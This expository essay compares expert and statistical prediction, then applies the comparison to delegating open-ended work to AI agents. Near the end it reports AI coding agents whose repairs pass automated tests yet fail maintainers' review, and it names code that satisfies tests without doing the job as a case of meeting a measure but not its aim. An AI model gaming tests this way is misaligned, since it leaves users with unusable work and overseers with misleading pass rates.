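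Lin and colleagues tested the effect of information using two other groups of offenders, each assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk checklist. Some participants saw only an offender's age, sex and number of past arrests. Others saw age, sex and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as work, drinking and criminal history. People ranked the offenders about as well as a statistical model given the same facts when they had the short list and no feedback. The longer list improved the model's rankings but hardly changed the people's. In the group where 9 per cent returned to prison, the half that participants with the longer list considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned, compared with 50 per cent expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74 per cent according to the LSI-R and 80 per cent according to the statistical model.

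Dressel and Farid's tie therefore seems to have depended more on the short list of cues and the nearly even base rate than on feedback. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested Lin's results. Both experiments used lay people who made only 50 predictions, so they can't show how years of feedback would affect a judge's predictions. Judges may never learn what happened to a defendant after sentencing or bail. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and later tell them the outcomes, though they expect this to reduce overestimates of risk more than it improves the ranking of defendants.

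### Kind and wicked environments

Even a judge who received such reports would learn only about released defendants. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people get plentiful, accurate feedback that links outcomes to the right judgments or actions. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

Hogarth's example of misleading feedback comes from *The Right Track* (1980), by the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. Thomas describes an eminent doctor at Roosevelt Hospital in New York, where Thomas's father was an intern in 1905. The doctor was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages by feeling patients' tongues. His diagnoses turned out to be right a week or so later because he was spreading typhoid with his hands as he went from bed to bed.

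This is a family story, not a documented outbreak, but it shows why accurate predictions can be poor evidence of skill. The doctor's feedback was fairly quick and consistently confirmed his belief, so more of it would only have made him more confident. A formula fitted to the ward's records would have done no better, because the doctor's opinion would have looked like an excellent cue. To discover the mistake, someone would have had to compare the patients he touched with similar patients he did not, or persuade him to wash his hands between beds.

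A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as a successful sepsis alert does. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study of violence on a psychiatric ward in which a formula did better than the clinicians. The clinicians may have looked less accurate because staff took precautions with the patients whom clinicians thought dangerous, giving those patients less opportunity to become violent. Dawes and colleagues object that critics offer such explanations without data and need a new one for every study. That is a fair reply to a general defense of experts, but any such precautions would still make it harder for clinicians to learn from what happened on the ward.

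*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives a more general account, comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error. One of the paper's examples of a mismatch is a personnel manager who hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and so never sees how the others would have performed. The high scorers may also get the best mentors, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. Or the local university may lower its admission standards, so that the strongest applicants stop applying and the manager's experience no longer fits the applicant pool.

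A larger sample may not help with any of these problems, because the missing or distorted cases do not average out. Faster feedback doesn't help either, since a manager who learned every new employee's performance within a week would still know nothing about the people the company had turned away. The same gaps would mislead a statistician, unless the company hired some low scorers as an experiment.

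Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of random noise may allow less accurate predictions than some wicked ones. Noise causes errors even in a kind environment, so they go too far when they argue that any errors there must come from the person, for example from combining the cues badly. Rorer and Goldberg's packet was about as kind as a training environment can be, yet Goldberg's rule still got about 30 per cent of the test cases wrong. Only the errors that judges made beyond these could be due to how they used the scales.

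Kind environments can also be built. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants worked on probability problems that people usually get wrong. Their answers were quite accurate when they could run a simulation and watch the outcomes one at a time instead of relying on a description.

### Weather forecasting

Hogarth's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. In a passage quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), he describes a meteorologist who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information and gets accurate, timely feedback. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature has a definite answer within about a day, so someone who makes one every day gets 365 results a year. The forecast also has no effect on the weather.

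Forecasters become very good under these conditions, but they do not clearly beat formulas. The temperature forecasts of the four forecasters correlated .96 with the actual temperatures. Forecasters work with numerical guidance, which starts with a computer simulation of the atmosphere. A regression equation, fitted to past simulations and the weather that followed, then turns the simulation into a forecast for a particular place. In 2005 Jeff Baars and Clifford Mass compared a year of forecasts by the US National Weather Service with this kind of guidance at 29 places. An average of three sets of guidance generally matched or beat the human forecasters. The forecasters did best relative to the guidance on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

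The forecasters could look at the guidance before making their own forecasts, so they started with an advantage. Their relative success in unusual weather suggests that they sometimes recognised when the equations would be wrong. On ordinary days they could add little. The equations are based on the same measurements that forecasters learn from, and can use years of them from every weather station.

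AI weather models learn how the atmosphere usually develops from decades of recorded weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one, called AIFS, as a regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. It reported that AIFS outperformed the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20 per cent. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models in December 2025. The main one used a tiny fraction of the computing power of the agency's conventional model and predicted the paths of tropical storms better, but it was worse at predicting their strength.

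These systems still depend on conventional methods to estimate the current weather. They may also be less accurate for events unlike those in their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that the leading physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than several AI models did. All of these comparisons are between computer models, so they do not show how much a human forecaster can add to an AI forecast.

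### How long it takes to notice a failure

Suppose a formula has been right 70 per cent of the time and its accuracy falls to 60 per cent. Its owners want to test for a fall with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one this large. The number of scored cases they need is approximately

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

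where *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ the new one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance. With accuracies of .70 and .60, *n* is (0.754 + 0.412)²/0.01, or about 136. The owners should raise the alarm if 86 or fewer of the 136 predictions are correct.

The table compares how long this takes for an online shop that makes 1,000 predictions a day and learns the results the next day, and for the charity, which makes 20 loans a year and waits two years to learn how they turn out.

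| Fall in accuracy | Scored cases needed | Online shop | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 35 | 2 days | just under 4 years |
| 70% to 60% | 136 | 2 days | about 9 years |
| 70% to 65% | 534 | 2 days | about 29 years |
| 70% to 68% | 3,286 | 5 days | about 166 years |

The charity could get results sooner by sharing records with others. If 20 similar charities used the same formula, together they would make 136 loans in about four months and have the results two years later. Adding more charities could shorten the four months but not the two years. A company that gave an AI agent projects whose success took two years to judge would also have to wait at least that long for results.

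A loan officer's accuracy is at least as hard to check as a formula's. If the charity relied on an officer instead, and the officer's accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, the charity would still need about 136 results to detect the fall. Collecting them would take more than nine years if the officer made fewer than 20 of the decisions each year, whereas a shared formula can be tested on all the decisions.

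The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that accuracy falls suddenly, that the old figure is exactly right, that the cases are independent and that the owners test the formula only once. A recession could ruin many of the charity's borrowers at once, and 136 loans would then provide less evidence than 136 independent ones. Owners who tested a sound formula on 20 separate batches of cases would expect one false alarm.

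A fall in overall accuracy doesn't show what has gone wrong. Dawes and colleagues recommend a test for someone who suspects that the best formula changed at a particular time. With one cue, the equation is

outcome = *a* + *b* × cue + *c* × after + *d* × (after × cue).

"After" is 0 for cases before the suspected change and 1 for later ones. If *c* differs from zero but *d* does not, outcomes have moved up or down by the same amount for all cases. If *d* differs from zero, the cue's weight has changed. The test can detect problems that don't show up in the hit rate, such as one cue becoming less useful while another becomes more so, but it requires outcomes from both periods.

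## A fixed criterion

Comparing an expert with a formula, or checking whether a forecaster has got worse, means treating some recorded outcome as the right answer. An outcome is suitable for this, and counts as a fixed criterion, if it was chosen before anyone made a prediction, can be measured, is what both the expert and the formula are trying to predict, and is close to what the person making the decision wants.

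Choosing the outcome beforehand stops a researcher from picking whichever one favours the expert or the formula. If the two are equally good and are scored on five unrelated outcomes, each will come out ahead on at least one about 97 per cent of the time (1 − .5⁵). Predictions cannot be scored unless the outcome is measured. The comparison is unfair to one side if the two are predicting different things, as may have happened when Einhorn scored pathologists' ratings of severity against survival.

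A contest can meet these three requirements even if nobody cares about the outcome being predicted. For example, a researcher could run a fair contest to predict how many pages each patient's file will contain by the end of the year, but this would give hospitals no reason to act on the result. A hospital would have a reason only if the outcome were close to something it wanted.

The table grades six outcomes that researchers have used, or could use, as criteria.

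| Outcome | Chosen beforehand | Measurable | Same for both sides | Close to the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a set period | Easily | Almost perfectly | Yes | Usually, though patients also care how they live |
| Loan default | Easily | Well, but only for loans the bank made | Yes | Fairly, though the bank wants profit |
| Recorded rearrest | Easily | Well | Only if experts forecast arrest and not danger | Partly, since many crimes lead to no arrest |
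| College grades | Easily | Well | Yes | Partly, since colleges also want later achievement |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | Yes, from a list of categories | Only through another clinician's opinion | Usually | Depends on whether it guides treatment |
| Therapy outcome | Only if someone picks one measure from several | Roughly | Often not | Very close, if the client helped to choose it |

The outcomes that are easiest to measure are not always the closest to the aim. Courts keep good records of arrests but would rather know about crimes. A client's view of whether therapy helped is close to the purpose of therapy but hard to score. Even loan default can be a slightly misleading measure for a bank, because a borrower who often pays late and incurs fees may earn the bank more than one who repays early.

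### When the expert helps to write the answer

Contamination occurs when the expert's own judgment helps determine the recorded outcome. Wittman's study of electroshock therapy is a likely example, because a staff meeting judged the patients' recovery. Grove and Meehl give the results for 343 patients in five categories, from full remission to no improvement. Across all categories, the prediction scale was right about 81 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent. Any contamination would have favoured the psychiatrists, so it cannot explain why the scale was more accurate.

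If the expert and the formula are closer in accuracy, letting the expert's prediction influence the recorded outcome could change which one scores higher. Suppose an expert predicts a yes-or-no outcome correctly 60 per cent of the time and a formula 70 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In a fifth of cases, the staff who record the outcome copy the expert's prediction. The expert's score rises to .80 × .60 + .20 × 1, or 68 per cent. In the copied cases, the formula is marked correct only when it agrees with the expert, which happens 54 per cent of the time (.70 × .60 + .30 × .40). Its score therefore falls to .80 × .70 + .20 × .54, or about 67 per cent, slightly below the expert's.

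A researcher can prevent this kind of copying by having someone who has not seen the forecasts record the outcomes. This does not help when the forecast changes the outcome itself, as it can in intensive care, so even death, which is nearly ideal as a measurement, can be a contaminated criterion.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Even an uncontaminated criterion can be the wrong one. Proxy error is the gap between the outcome people record and the outcome they care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a large proxy error in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in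 the following year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race as a cue, predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the cutoff for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost made them look healthier than they were. They cost less because they received less care for the same illnesses, for reasons that may include transport, work, distrust and discrimination.

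Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of outcome mattered by training three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
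| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome an algorithm was trained to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Someone looking only at accuracy might have missed the importance of this choice, because each algorithm also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well.

In a better-known simulation from the same research, Obermeyer and colleagues raised the share of Black patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. But the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, information no algorithm would have in advance. The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is probably a better guide to what a hospital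 could achieve by changing the criterion alone.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed. But laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When the researchers and the manufacturer switched to an index combining health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent.

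Human judgment corrected very little of the error. Doctors could consider enrolling any patient whose score was above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that figure 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Cross-validation compares forecasts with the recorded outcome, so if that outcome is cost, a larger sample only makes the algorithm better at predicting cost.

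*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when a formula predicts a proxy, adding a cue may improve its forecasts of the proxy but worsen its forecasts of the true outcome. Suppose people who live near a clinic use it more but are no sicker than anyone else. Including distance from the clinic would improve a forecast of cost but rank people who live far away below equally ill people who live nearby. Including neighbourhood can have the same effect when a formula predicts arrest as a proxy for crime, because some neighbourhoods are more heavily policed.

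### Judges with other aims

A decision-maker may also want several things at once, which makes it harder to say that a single recorded outcome is the right one. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with New York City judges deciding whether defendants should await trial in jail or at home. State law told the judges to consider whether a defendant would fail to return to court, and the study used this as its main criterion, calling it "crime" for short.

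In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

These estimates are hard to make because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the courts' practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They could take the people whom lenient judges had released, have the algorithm choose some of them to jail until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate, and compare the results with that judge's. This comparison requires only observed outcomes. A simulation that covers all defendants also has to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved, so it rests on stronger assumptions.

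A judge might still have a good reason to reject the algorithm's ranking. For example, a judge who cares more about violence than about missed court dates may jail a dangerous defendant who would have turned up, and scoring only missed court dates would count that decision as a mistake. Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same jailing rate avoids penalising a judge for wanting to jail fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed other differences in judges' goals by measuring more outcomes. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

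This answer is convincing for any aim that someone can name and measure. It is less complete for aims the data don't record, such as letting a defendant keep a job or look after a sick parent. Such aims seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because judges would have to find such cases mostly among the defendants most likely to miss court, but the records can't rule this out.

The estimated gains also depend on courts following the algorithm's ranking, but judges who are shown a score may use it in other ways. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. When the judges also saw an estimate of the risk of reoffending, the probability of a prison sentence fell from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent for relatively poor ones.

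### Holt's objection

Predicting what a defendant will do is at least a central part of a bail judge's job. Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist and Meehl's friendly critic for 40 years, thought the contests with formulas tested a much smaller part of clinicians' work. Holt pointed out in a 1958 article that before there is any information to combine, someone has to study the outcome, work out which characteristics might affect it and find ways of observing them. Clinicians use judgment at each of these stages, but the contests mostly scored the final step of combining the information. Other defenders of clinical judgment added that clinicians want to understand their patients, or to change what would otherwise happen to them, and that neither is the same as forecasting.

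Grove and Meehl call the appeal to understanding "an immoral argument". Patients, insurers and taxpayers pay clinicians to help make decisions, and Grove and Meehl argue that a clinician who puts the satisfaction of understanding first is neglecting that task. Whether understanding improves decisions is an empirical question, and they read the comparative studies as showing that it adds little beyond what a formula captures.

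Their reply about changing behaviour is that choosing a treatment involves a prediction, even if nobody states it, because anyone who chooses one hopes it will make a good outcome more likely or a bad one less likely. Doing nothing is also a choice with predicted consequences. Small decisions during therapy involve predictions too. A therapist who stays silent instead of offering an interpretation will usually explain, if asked, that in their experience silence tends to work better at such moments.

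The reply is correct, but it concerns how much difference a treatment will make, whereas most of the studies scored forecasts of how a patient will do. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care requires estimates of its effect on each person. The health systems avoided this problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. But suppose a nurse's visits would reduce a very ill patient's risk of going into hospital from 90 to 85 per cent, and a healthier patient's risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Ranking patients by risk, even perfectly, would send the nurse to the very ill patient, who would benefit less. Clinicians may be no better than formulas at predicting the effects of treatment, but studies in which formulas forecast outcomes more accurately do not establish that clinicians are worse at it.

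Grove and Meehl accept that clinicians contribute in other ways. They call clinical experience an invaluable source of ideas and the only way to learn certain skills, such as how to question a client. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) had already warned statisticians not to conclude from the findings that clinicians "don't actually add anything".

Holt conceded the original point in 1986. He wrote that if many clinicians still believed they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer, this was foolish and at times unethical, but that Meehl was arguing for something already accepted. By then the two sides agreed about scored predictions but still differed over how much of a clinician's work consists of them, a question that more studies of the same kind could not settle.

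### The costs of different mistakes

Two people can also agree on a prediction and be right to act differently. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of frost tonight to two fruit growers. Either grower can run heaters for £1,000, which would save the whole crop. Without heaters, a frost would cost the cherry grower £10,000 and the apple grower, whose trees are barely in flower, £3,000. If *p* is the chance of frost, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of the heaters, a grower who wants to keep average costs down should run them when

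*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

The cherry grower's threshold is 10 per cent and the apple grower's is 33 per cent. The cherry grower should therefore pay for the heaters, because the average loss without them is £2,000, but the apple grower, whose average loss is only £600, should not.

The hit rate does not reflect this difference. If both growers had to answer yes or no, "no frost" would be right four times in five, but a cherry grower who acted on that answer every time would keep losing crops. An expert who appears to predict too many failures may be in a similar position. A parole officer who puts a prisoner's risk at 30 per cent might write "will fail" because a serious crime seems much worse than a longer stay in prison. Such an entry will be wrong more often than not as a forecast, but it may be reasonable as a recommendation.

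One remedy is to record the probability and the decision separately. Researchers can then compare the probability with what happened, and anyone who disagrees with the decision can say whether they dispute the officer's estimate of the risk or the importance the officer gives to each kind of mistake. A formula can weight the mistakes once somebody has stated how much each kind matters. Researchers can estimate the probability from past outcomes, but those outcomes cannot fully determine the weights, since parole records cannot show how many extra months in prison it is right to impose to prevent one assault.

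### Goals that people dispute or revise

Sometimes people disagree about the goal itself. Suppose a town council asks a designer to improve the market square. Shopkeepers want more customers, residents want fewer lorries, and a conservation group wants to keep the old paving. A traffic engineer and a formula could both predict the number of lorries under each design, and counting the lorries would show which prediction was closer. But nobody can yet say which better predicts the best design, because residents and shopkeepers could accept the same forecasts and still rank the designs in opposite orders.

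The council could settle the matter by weighting each aim equally, much as Denver did when it chose police bullets. A prediction of a design's total score could then be right or wrong, but there would still be no correct set of weights. Measuring health poses a milder version of the same problem. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that there is no single, precise way to do it, and their three algorithms would have selected noticeably different people for extra care.

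Some goals change while people are working toward them. A client might see a therapist about poor sleep and decide two months later that the real trouble is an unhappy marriage. If the client leaves the marriage and still sleeps badly, the therapy has failed by the original goal but may have succeeded by the new one. A prediction at the first session that the client's sleep would not improve was correct, but it may no longer matter much to the client.

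Asking the client at the end whether therapy helped would produce a measurable outcome that is close to the client's current aim. It would also bring back contamination, because the therapist helped the client arrive at that aim and so helped set the standard. Judging the therapist's work by the original aim would avoid this, but the client no longer wants what that aim describes.

Grove and Meehl's claim that an ideal formula exists applies to "any prespecified predictand", meaning any outcome specified in advance. The client and the council have not yet specified one. They can still do so partway through, and predictions made after that can be judged right or wrong. But if they choose too early or too narrowly, people may satisfy the measure without achieving the aim, as when an AI system writes code that passes its automated tests but would fail a full review.

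## Open-ended work delegated to AI, condition by condition

People who delegate a job to an AI agent often leave the goal partly unspecified. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts this open-ended delegation with "atomic execution", where an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task. Many jobs combine the two. For example, a programmer may specify exactly which tests a program must pass but not how readable the code should be.

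The cases and feedback that favoured statistical prediction also matter when people delegate open-ended work to AI. Developers need them to train the system, though these can come from other tasks. Users need them from the delegated task itself to find out how well the system does it. An AI system can therefore be good at work that nobody can easily score, or bad at it without anyone noticing.

### Five kinds of delegated work

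The table gives a rough assessment of five kinds of work. The details would vary with the bank, city or client.

| Work | Stable relation | Repeated cases | Feedback | Fixed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring | Usually, until a recession or a new kind of borrower | Thousands of similar loans | Takes months or years, and covers only loans the bank made | Default, which is fairly close to the bank's aim |
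| Driving | Mostly, though road layouts and traffic change | Millions of ordinary miles, few examples of any one odd scene | Immediate for crashes, often missing for near misses | Crashes and injuries, which leave out some bad driving |
| Code with automatic tests | Exact for a given set of tests, though the surrounding software changes | Many small tasks in differing projects | Seconds or minutes | The tests, which cover part of what the programmer wants |
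| A freelance project | Depends on the client's taste and the market | Many of the same general type, few for the same client | Days or weeks | The client's acceptance, often only partly spelled out |
| An organisation's strategy | Weak, because rivals and customers react | A few major decisions a year at most | Years, and mixed with other causes | Disputed, and often revised |

A task can fail one condition and still meet another. A bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, whereas a programmer gets test results almost at once. But the bank learns more of what it wants to know from a default than the programmer does from a passed test.

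Open-ended work can also meet these conditions in part. A freelancer who describes kitchen goods for online shops does nearly the same job hundreds of times, while one who designs a museum exhibition may never do another like it. Strategy work has some repetitive parts, such as quarterly sales forecasts, which managers can compare with actual sales. Major strategic decisions are much harder to score. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent takes about 136 scored cases, so a board that makes four major decisions a year would need about 34 years to collect enough, and its members would have to agree on which decisions had been right.

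### Checking work and undoing it

Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task that someone might delegate. One is verifiability, or how difficult and costly it is to check the result. Formal proofs are easy to check, so it hardly matters who produced them. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so delegating it requires either a trusted agent or a lot of expensive supervision. Another characteristic is subjectivity, or how much success depends on preference. They suggest that a subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, needs a person to supply the values and comment on successive drafts.

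One proposed remedy for work that is hard to verify is "contract-first decomposition", in which nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to check its outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked by an available method, such as an automated test.

Dividing a job into pieces that can be checked works well when the pieces add up to the whole. For the magazine publisher who wants to stop subscribers leaving, an agent could divide the job into finding the ten most common complaints, comparing rivals' prices and repairing the cancellation page, and someone could check each piece. Subscribers could still keep leaving at the same rate even if all three were done perfectly. Checking the pieces would not test whether they were the right three things to do, which was the open-ended part of the job.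 The publisher would still have to wait and see whether the number of subscribers changed.

Reversibility, another item on the list, is how far someone can undo the effects of a task. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not. Reversibility affects the cost of a mistake but does not directly affect how accurately anyone can predict, so it is not one of the four conditions for statistical prediction. If an agent makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its actions, and each mistake costs £20 to put right, the average cost is £1 per action. At the same error rate, if each mistake is permanent and costs £20,000, the average is £1,000 per action.

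Being able to reverse a change can also help supply missing cases. The publisher could show a new cancellation page to a tenth of visitors for a week, compare them with the rest, and drop the new page if the old one did better. It could not make that comparison if it announced a price rise to every subscriber.

### Proofs and game code

Computer-checked proofs come closest to meeting all the conditions. The author writes each proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program usually gives a result quickly and applies the same standard to every author.

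A checker of this kind can also help train an AI system. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by attempting millions of formal problems while Lean checked its proofs. The problems differed but shared one criterion, so they formed a very long series of cases. AI systems have since solved much harder problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

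The checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose someone wants a theorem about numbers between 5 and 10 but swaps the limits, so that it covers numbers greater than 10 and less than 5. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. A person still has to read the statement, though this is usually far less work than checking the proof.

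Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have a similarly exact test. In "matching decompilation", they try to write code that produces the same machine instructions as the original game. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. A moderately sized game used to take a group of contributors years, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026). The administrator of decomp.dev, which hosted such projects, wrote that recent models can greatly speed up the process when people guide them and review the code.

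The site closed in October 2026 because its administrator believed AI had broken the community. The site had always shown what percentage of each game contributors had finished, and watching that figure rise kept people motivated when every fraction of a percentage point took real effort. With AI, it became "a hollow numbers game", and some people ran models just to raise the percentage. The definition of the score had not changed, but a higher score no longer meant that people had worked together and learned how a game was made, which was what the community valued.

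### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

Driving lacks an exact test but has an enormous number of cases. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

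In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

This resembles Meehl's broken leg example. Patrol cars blocking a road are a rare and decisive fact, and people know to stop even if they have never encountered one of these roadblocks. Their advantage comes from understanding what police officers do, which they learned mostly outside the car. However, human drivers sometimes enter closed roads too, and a fair comparison would need to count how often.

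Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything, so the closure would not have changed its injury-crash rate. That rate is a good criterion, and the company has plenty of data on it, but it does not count a car that ignores the police without injuring anyone. Someone has to notice that kind of failure and decide that it matters.

The 270-million-mile record is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. US traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average driving over the same distance would cause about three. This estimate is rough because the national figure includes fast rural roads, but with so few expected deaths, even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck.

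### Passing the tests and passing review

AI agents have improved quickly at passing the automatic tests that make coding seem ideal to delegate, but code that passes can still need work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with the judgment of people who would have to work with the code. In 2025 its staff reviewed an agent's work on 18 programming tasks. The agent passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use as written.

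A larger comparison in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent gets credit if its repair passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 repairs by five AI models. The maintainers did not know who had written each repair. They also reviewed 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them.

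METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68 per cent baseline. If maintainers approved 34 per cent of a model's repairs, its adjusted score was .34/.68, or 50 per cent. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review.

The adjustment may be too generous to the models. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If *t* is the true share of good repairs and *f* is the chance that a maintainer approves a bad one, then

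share approved = .68 × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

With 34 per cent approved, *t* is 50 per cent if *f* is zero and 41 per cent if *f* is 10 per cent.

Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the original problem, although they had passed the tests. In a working team, a reviewer would have sent these back with comments and the agent might have corrected them, but METR gave the agents only one attempt. It does not see the results as evidence of a fundamental limit. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Current models may score quite differently, but the reason for the gap remains, because programmers cannot write tests for everything a maintainer will care about.

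Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that tests for open-source repairs often check for one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this in only one of 27 problems where maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19 per cent.

The gains from AI are smaller for outcomes further from the tests. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not keep pace with activity either. At the top of that range, releases per unit of activity fell by more than half. Some of the extra work may have improved programs without adding releases, or may lead to releases later.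 But a company that judged AI by the amount of code would see a much larger benefit than one that counted finished products.

### Work that experts have to judge

Much professional work cannot be graded automatically. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who have an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in each occupation compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) concluded in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching the professionals' quality.

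Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed about 71 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random between two pieces, they would have agreed 50 per cent of the time, so the experts only partly shared a standard. An automated grader agreed with an expert nearly as often, about 66 per cent of the time.

To see what 71 per cent means, leave ties aside and suppose that one piece of work really is better. If each expert independently picks it with probability *q*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

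*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = .71, so *q* is about .82.

On this reading, each expert is right 82 per cent of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92 per cent. OpenAI could then make the criterion more reliable by paying for more opinions.

Suppose instead that the experts have different tastes, and that 82 per cent of them would prefer the first piece. Two experts chosen at random would again agree 71 per cent of the time, but neither would be mistaken. A larger panel would give a better estimate of how many experts prefer each piece, but it would not help a client who shares the minority's taste. The agreement rate alone cannot show whether experts disagree because some are mistaken or because their tastes differ. Both probably happen in GDPval, which includes work with a right answer, such as the total in an accountant's spreadsheet, and work that depends on taste, such as a designer's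 brochure.

### Messy tasks

In 2025 METR also measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that agents could complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. The 170 tasks mainly involved software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The task length at which an agent succeeds half the time had been doubling about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all the tasks could be scored automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. The trend might therefore be less favourable for ordinary work.

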